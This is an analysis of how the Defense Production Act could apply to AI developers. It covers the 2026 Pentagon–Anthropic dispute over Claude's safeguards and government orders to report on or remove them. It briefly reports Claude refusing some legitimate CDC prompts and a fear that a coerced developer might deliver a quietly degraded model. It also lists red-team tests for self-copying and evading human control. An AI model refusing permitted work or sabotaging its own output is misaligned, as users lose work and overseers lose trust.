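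The government might also have to compensate the developer. During the First World War it took over the output of a power company at Niagara Falls, which cut off the water that a paper mill used to run its machines. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's property and owed it compensation. A developer whose chips went to a rival would look more like the paper mill than the gold mines, since somebody else would be using what it had lost. The government could therefore find it cheaper to make a developer stop training than to give its compute to another company.

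### Attaching safety or security conditions

Officials could use allocation to set conditions on AI development, as well as to stop it or speed it up. The words "upon such conditions" suggest that Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to developers that protected their model weights from theft, or that tested their models and shared the results.

The Supreme Court considered the same words in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). A fuel-oil dealer in Washington had delivered many thousands of gallons without collecting ration coupons, and officials restricted its trade in oil for most of a year. The Court upheld the order because a dealer who ignored the quotas was an "inefficient and wasteful conduit" for a scarce product. It also said that officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish someone, and that any condition they imposed had to serve the purpose of the allocation.

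Security conditions would meet that test fairly easily. If the government gave a developer chips for the war effort and Chinese spies then stole the resulting model, the allocation would have helped the enemy. Officials could make a similar case for requiring tests of whether a model follows instructions reliably, since the armed forces would depend on it. Conditions about harms with little connection to defense, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers, would be harder to justify.

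Conditions would work only while developers needed something from the government. A company that already had enough chips could ignore conditions on new ones, unless Commerce also allocated existing capacity. Officials might also be very reluctant to cut off a developer that failed its security review if the Pentagon relied on its models daily. The threat of a cutoff would be more credible against smaller developers, but their models might not be the ones that most needed testing.

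### How Congress might narrow the power

The main House bill to renew the Act, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a) of Title I, so that the president would have to deem an order or allocation necessary. It would also add a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency as a condition in section 101(b).

The Congressional Research Service reads that condition as a limit on every use of Title I, which would rule out priority orders in ordinary peacetime. That reading relies on the same broad paraphrase of section 101(b). The bill places the new condition beside the existing findings and, like them, it applies to control of general distribution in the civilian market. Read literally, the bill would let the Pentagon keep sending rated orders to AI developers without a declared emergency. If Congress wants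 the broader limit, it would be wise to write it into section 101(a).

The bill would also limit government control of the general distribution of a material to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. But other changes would give officials more power. The maximum fine for willfully disobeying Title I would rise tenfold, to $100,000, and agencies could waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under priority orders and allocations. The bill does not specify which regulations are relevant. An agency could waive the requirement to spread allocations equitably, and an aggressive agency might try to waive a federal safety rule that delayed delivery of a model.

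Congress has not enacted any of this, and by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In June the House bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding the same changes to the annual defense bill through an amendment published by the House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A much simpler amendment from French Hill of Arkansas, also published by the committee, would extend the Act to 2031 and leave Title I as it is.

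The House adopted a Hill amendment to renew the Act by voice vote, according to the floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. On July 22, it passed the defense bill, which would renew the Act through 2031, by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. If the House kept Hill's June wording, its bill contains none of Davidson's limits. The bill was stalled in the Senate at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In early November, banks and utilities were still urging lawmakers to use the defense bill to renew a separate cybersecurity law, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Davidson's limits could still return in a final compromise, but Title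 I expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

Even if Congress adopted all of these conditions, a president at war with China could satisfy most of them in a day. He can declare a national emergency by proclamation, without a vote of Congress. He might not need a new declaration, because President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI and advanced chips, and presidents routinely renew such declarations. During a war, "necessary" would not be much harder to establish than "necessary or appropriate", since the president would still make the judgment.

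The time limit could have more effect. A plan to ration AI chips across the civilian market would have to end after about 18 months, unless Congress changed the law or a court agreed that the president could restart the time limit. The War Production Board kept the gold mines closed for almost 33 months.

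## Whether the Act can force a company to remove a model's safeguards

The government made its most direct threat to use the Act against an AI developer in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon punished it without using the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government enforce such a demand. The answer probably depends on whether officials want the company to change its contract or the model itself.

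### The safeguards on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has had access to a government version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the safeguards on both versions in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
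|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model to national security users |
| Monitoring | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it has no power to intervene |
| Usage restrictions | Customers agree to a full list of prohibited uses | The Pentagon's terms allow more, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

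Anthropic's usage restrictions exist only in its contract with the Pentagon. The company has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Trained safeguards, by contrast, affect what the model does whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the commercial version of the model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Rewriting the contract alone would not have stopped the refusals, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

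### From the January memorandum to the courts

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. While the two sides were still trading drafts, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026 that required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services and gave officials 180 days to add it.

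On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

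Amodei publicly turned Hegseth down on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two procurement laws.

The administration seems not to have issued an order under the Act. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act by February 27. Lin's detailed history of the dispute, written six months later, mentions the threat but no order. Trump warned Anthropic that it would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out, but he didn't name the Act.

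Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what the procurement law allowed.

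The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the other procurement law and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

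On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. By September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

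Both cases are about whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether it may compel one.

### Why neither side gave way

The Pentagon's main argument was that a company should not control military decisions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that Hegseth told Amodei he would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon also had a practical worry, since an officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's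 Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer argued that a company embedded in military systems could not expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mostly because of reliability. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

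Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set these rules, rather than either side. He argues that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen.

### An order to drop the usage restrictions

Suppose the government ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude without its two usage restrictions. Officials would probably argue that they were asking for an existing product, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. They could then rely on the allocation power and treat the absence of usage restrictions as one of the "conditions" it lets the president set.

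Anthropic would probably reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. On that view, the order would be for a new product, and Commerce's rules let a company refuse to supply something it does not sell, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

Some facts that helped Anthropic before Judge Lin would hurt it here. To rebut the charge that it might sabotage military systems, the company showed that its usage policy was purely contractual and that it had no control over a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Those facts also suggest that Claude is the same product with or without the restrictions. Anthropic had also already varied its terms between customers, although it kept these two limits in every version that applied to the Pentagon.

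But the government's allocation argument also has a weakness. Commerce's rules reserve allocation for supply problems, and the Pentagon's problem with Claude was not a shortage. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Commerce could change its rules, but it would still be bound by the Supreme Court's 1944 fuel-oil decision, which held that conditions on an allocation must serve the allocation's purpose. It is not obvious how permission to use Claude in autonomous weapons would help distribute anything scarce.

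Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right, if only because Anthropic could comply just by giving up two contract clauses, without writing any code or training anything.

### An order to remove trained safeguards

The Pentagon may have wanted more than that. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Taken literally, that would mean training Claude to stop refusing requests.

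An order to remove a model's safeguards looks much more like a demand for a new product than for an existing one. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model the way companies update ordinary software. As the district court found, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the replacement before anyone uses it.

The government's best textual argument comes from the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. The president can designate any technology as critical, so he could designate AI models and describe retraining as a development service. But the definition shows only that the Act covers development services. A company could accept that and still deny that it has to perform a kind of development it has never offered to anyone.

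Rozenshtein draws heavily on the work of James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who has examined this gap in the law. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily make. He replies that if Congress had meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

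The Act's text gives the agencies some support. It lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, and a company that trained Claude is plainly capable of retraining it. But if capability were the only test, the president could order a developer to build almost any software he liked. The 2020 ventilator contract with General Motors does not settle whether capability is enough. GM had never sold ventilators, but it had already begun working with a company that did when Trump invoked the Act, so the case did not test whether GM could have refused.

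Baker's reading is therefore a strong objection to forced retraining but a weaker one to an order to lift usage restrictions, because Anthropic would first have to persuade a judge that Claude without those restrictions was a different product.

Forced retraining would also be hard to carry out. Officials could not use the priority power to make particular engineers do the work, and some might resign. The Pentagon would also have to trust the retrained model. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May, Katsas called models like Claude unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A reluctant company could deliver a model that refused less but also performed worse, and the Pentagon's tests might not reveal why. Officials who feared that Anthropic would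 secretly tamper with Claude should have been more worried about a version built under threat of prosecution.

### The tariff ruling and the locked iPhones

Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. In its most recent major case of this kind, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law on foreign emergencies did not authorize the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

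The Defense Production Act is harder to challenge under the major questions doctrine than the emergency law, because Congress wrote it to let the president direct industry. Rozenshtein concedes this but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. An order to drop two clauses from one supplier's contract might not raise a major question, but a claim that the president may redesign any AI model in the country almost certainly would.

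The tariff ruling does not guarantee that a challenge to the executive branch will succeed. Anthropic cited it in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) when it challenged the supply-chain designation in the D.C. Circuit, but lost.

The iPhone cases are a closer match for forced retraining. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing software to disable a phone's security features. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI dropped the best-known case, over a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, after it found another way to unlock it.

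The government would have a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act gives it power to compel companies, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other law. But in both cases the government wanted a company's engineers to build something that defeated a protection they had deliberately put into the product. A judge might well hesitate to find the power to require this in general language about contracts and services. Lifting usage restrictions would not raise the same problem, because Anthropic would not have to build anything.

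### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from forcing people to express views they reject. If a developer's decisions about training are like an editor's decisions about a newspaper, an order to train Claude to assist with mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it opposes.

Nobody knows whether courts will accept that comparison. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression. But several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for example, wondered whether a company would still be expressing itself if it left moderation decisions to an AI tool.

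The compelled-speech argument seems weaker for a military model than for a public chatbot. Soldiers and analysts using a classified version of Claude would have little reason to mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. A refusal to guide a drone also looks less like an opinion than a refusal to write propaganda does. Still, Anthropic has argued publicly for both of its limits, and it could put those views into effect through training. The argument would do little to protect usage restrictions, because dropping a clause from a contract does not make a company express anything.

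Lin's First Amendment ruling would not help Anthropic much in such a case. She held that the government may not punish a company for criticizing it, but did not decide whether the government may force a developer to change a model. Much of her evidence of retaliation came from Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks on Anthropic, including Trump's description of it as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". If an administration avoided such attacks and justified an order under the Act only by military need, a developer would find retaliation much harder to prove.

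### How a war would affect these arguments

Judges would probably defer more to the president during a war with China, and Anthropic's case offers some evidence for this. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

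A developer that asked for a temporary restraining order against wartime use of the Act would face the same comparison, with much more at stake for the government. It might have to comply for months before it got a ruling. If it won, it could restore its contract terms but not undo what the military had already done with the model. The precedent is imperfect because the judges were declining to make the Pentagon keep a supplier it didn't want, which is a smaller step than letting the Pentagon commandeer one.

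The major questions doctrine would probably lose much of its force. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it does not belong in national security cases, and other justices might find that more persuasive if American ships were under attack. The objection that the Pentagon has plenty of other vendors could also fail. If Chinese attacks shut down two rival developers' data centers, or if Claude were much better than other models at defending military networks, officials could credibly argue that they needed Claude in particular.

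In a war, Baker's argument would hold up better than the regulatory ground for refusing to supply something new. Commerce could quickly remove that ground, but Baker's argument depends on the text of the Act, which only Congress could change. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and could have included a clear power to order new products. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the same war.

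Protection against compelled speech can apply even in wartime. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), decided during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. But a war would give the government a stronger reason to override that protection. A court that treated training as speech would probably ask whether the Pentagon could meet its need in a less intrusive way, such as by using another company's model.

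Anthropic's worry about reliability would remain just as strong. If Claude makes too many errors to choose targets without human supervision, an order under the Act will not change that. The Pentagon might reasonably accept more mistakes in a desperate war. But it would be wise to listen to the developer about where mistakes were likely, and a company under compulsion might be less forthcoming.

### Both a risk and indispensable

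Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to military systems or as a company whose help was essential to the military. Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not fear sabotage, because an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as vital to national defense. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that a deal was "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities.

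The two positions can both be true, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes the distrust more worrying. When Claude was the only AI model in the military's most sensitive systems, one defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". But the remedies conflict, because a supply-chain designation is meant to remove a product from military systems, whereas an order under the Act would bring it in or keep it there.

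If the government now tried to use the Act against Anthropic, the company's lawyers would surely cite the designation in its defense. They could also point out that the Pentagon had been moving its classified work to other models. Neither fact would necessarily defeat the order, since the president only has to deem it "necessary or appropriate", but both would make his judgment look less sincere.

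### A threat can work without an order

Hegseth's threat could be useful even without a winning legal argument. Baker observes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get results through consultation. Uncertainty about the law adds to that leverage. An executive who thinks her company would probably win in court may still give in if losing could mean prosecution. There may also be nothing for a judge to review until the government issues an order.

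The events of 2026 are only weak evidence that such threats work. Anthropic refused two days after the meeting. By February 25, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, but this was probably too early for the threat to explain it. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement around the time of the break with Anthropic, when it had an obvious commercial reason to do so. The administration also had other ways to pressure Anthropic, such as the export controls it imposed on two of the company's new models in June (Masnick 2026, on the blog Techdirt).

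A threat to use the Act might be more effective in a war with China. In February the Pentagon could expel Anthropic because it had other suppliers and six months to switch. If the Pentagon could not go even a few weeks without a leading model during a war, the model's developer would have little reason to believe a threat of exclusion and would be much more likely to expect an order under the Act.

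## Using the Act to require reports and safety tests

Hegseth threatened to use the Act to loosen the limits on an AI model. In 2023 the Biden administration had used a different part of the Act, section 705, to find out how dangerous the largest models were. That section lets the government demand information from companies but not force them to build, sell or withhold anything.

### What section 705 lets the president demand

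Section 705 of the Act lets the president require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take testimony under oath. The president can do this through regulations, subpoenas or other means. Because the power covers "any person", officials could ask a cloud company who rents its chips. They could also summon a safety researcher and ask whether her employer's report had left anything out.

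The president has discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate", but the information must be for administering or enforcing the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Before starting an inquiry, officials must also define its scope and purpose and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that had already given its test results to one agency could therefore object if another demanded them.

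Willfully refusing a demand carries the same penalties as violating a priority order, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. For a large developer, contempt would probably be the bigger financial threat, because a judge can impose fines that grow every day.

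Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

Under section 705, the power continues for two years after the Act lapses. But the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, so the two-year extension may have little effect. If Congress let the Act lapse on December 11, a developer that received a demand the next day would have a good argument for challenging it.

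### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Much of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 used the Act to impose duties on private companies. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing or showed an intent to develop "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

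The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, its weights), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting security holes in many computer systems, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, so developers had to report even models they had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

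Officials can't measure what a model can do before it exists, so the order also set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until Commerce defined its own.

| Subject | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security of the training process and the weights, who held the weights, red-team results |
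| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Computing cluster in one data center | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave. Companies had to report the results of relevant red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, including any changes that improved the results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, produced guidance on red-teaming, the relevant tests were those on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

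### How many chips the thresholds meant

The leading AI chips of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at their peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and 30,000 chips contribute 1.2 × 10^19. A developer with 30,000 such chips would therefore cross the general threshold of 10^26 operations in about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth as many operations, so at first the threshold mostly affected models that companies were still planning.

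The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. The same 30,000 chips would reach it in about two hours and 20 minutes, and 100 chips would reach it in 29 days. The threshold could therefore apply to a small biotechnology company that didn't consider itself a frontier AI developer.

The cluster threshold instead counted theoretical maximum speed, regardless of utilization, so reaching 10^20 operations per second took 100,000 of these chips. A developer with 30,000 chips would not have to report its cluster, although it would have to report the model it trained there. A cloud company with 100,000 chips would have to report the cluster even if it never trained a model of its own.

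Fixed thresholds cover more companies as chips improve. If each chip could perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second, 20,000 chips would be enough to make a reportable cluster, and a training run on 30,000 would pass 10^26 operations in about 19 days. Raising the thresholds would offset this, but better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is probably more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 in 2023. Commerce could revise the thresholds, but it would have needed to consider both trends.

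### What the order did not require

On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies needed "to meet that bar".

Section 4.2 of the order did not require a model to achieve a particular score on safety tests, and it did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to comply with a common standard. A developer could have reported that its model gave good instructions for making a dangerous virus, then released the model without violating section 4.2.

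The order did not clearly require a company to run tests. Commerce later described the reporting duty as covering red-team testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that tested very little would have had little to disclose. Officials would at least have learned that it hadn't tested much, and could have pressed it to do more. But a company worried about how the government would react to bad results might have preferred not to test for them.

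### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing the one-time survey with quarterly reports. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), would have required companies to report what they had done and what they planned to do in the following six months. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only changes. A company that stopped meeting the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

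The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). It counted only clusters whose chips were networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster, up from 100 in Biden's order. Companies would also have had to answer Commerce's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. The six-month outlook was probably the most useful part for safety, because officials would usually have learned of a training run before it began. If companies reported only past activity, a 96-day run could be over before officials read about it.

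### Whether Commerce was surveying or regulating

Critics thought Biden was using a law about industrial supply to regulate AI. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called parts of the order "a significant overreach of presidential statutory authority". It argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that the Act's definition of national defense did not cover general oversight of AI.

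In the proposed rule, Commerce noted that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know, it said, which companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce also argued that the country had to prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons, and that test results would show where to invest in defenses.

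Most of this reasoning fits section 705 well. An army that plans to put a model into a missile launcher needs to know how the model behaves, and Congress expressly authorized studies of what industry can do for national defense. The argument about adversaries fits less well, because testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen reveals little about industry's capacity to supply the armed forces. But the Act also covers homeland security, and the president has discretion over what information he needs. Commerce probably had the better legal argument as long as it only asked for information.

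The critics would have had a stronger case if Commerce had started using the reports to approve models informally. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal, gave them some reason to worry. It said the information would be vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulation than a survey. But the proposal itself contained no such standards.

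No court ruled on the dispute before President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The rule Commerce was writing never took effect. But the revocation canceled only the instruction to collect the reports. Section 705 and the 2012 order that lets Commerce use it remained in force, so the department could send out a new survey without a new law.

### The voluntary reviews of 2026

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, uses those measurements to decide which models count as "covered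 frontier models".

The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. An earlier outline would have allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

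The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long their early access may last. The government and a developer could in principle agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

Biden's order selected models by computing power, with public thresholds, so a developer could work out months in advance whether it would have to report. Trump's order uses secret criteria that measure ability, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a developer may not know whether its model qualifies. Measuring ability is better in principle, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But Trump's order considers only cybersecurity, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens and poor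 at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order specifically covered biological risks.

The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary system's coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. During training and deployment, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should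 check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord covers more risks than the June order and reaches further into a company's daily work, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that Congress or regulators may eventually turn the measures into law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

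Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for artificial intelligence in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order does not affect what developers must test or report.

### Whether the result is licensing in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic took both models off the market, so Americans lost access too. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed reluctantly and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".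 On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same officials carried an implicit threat. Some writers on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary program a "de facto involuntary" approval system.

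"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to those models in June and July, because officials decided when each could reach the public and the companies had little practical choice. But a real licensing law would include published criteria, a deadline for officials and a right of appeal, and the June order has none of these. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but still had not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. That secrecy also makes it hard to know whether officials have delayed any release since the summer.

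*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues, probably correctly, that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and the June order invokes no particular statute. But the government did not need a permit system to stop Anthropic, because it could use export controls, which have their own statutory basis.

Biden's order used the Act to compel disclosure and left release decisions to the companies. In 2026 disclosure was voluntary, but the government delayed the release of one leading model and forced two others off the market without using the Act. Anyone who cares mainly about keeping dangerous models away from the public might prefer the 2026 approach, at least while the people running it have good judgment. But it gives a developer much less protection from officials who want to punish it or favor a rival.

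### How quickly a wartime president could make these duties compulsory

A president at war with China could require reports almost at once. Commerce took 88 days to send its first survey, but it now has a questionnaire to start from and a public list of thresholds. It would have to define the purpose of the inquiry and check what information other agencies already had, which might take a few days. Requiring quarterly reports would ordinarily take a regulation with at least 30 days for public comment. But section 709 of the Act lets officials issue a temporary regulation first if urgent circumstances make that wait impracticable, as a war surely would.

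Other duties would take longer or require other powers. The times in this table are rough guesses based on events in 2024 and 2026.

| Duty | Likely source of power | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Report training plans, chips, security and existing test results | Section 705 | Days |
| Let government experts test a model | Section 705's inspection power, or a priority order for access | Weeks, with a serious risk of a lawsuit |
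| Carry out new safety tests | A priority order for testing, or a condition on allocated chips | Weeks |
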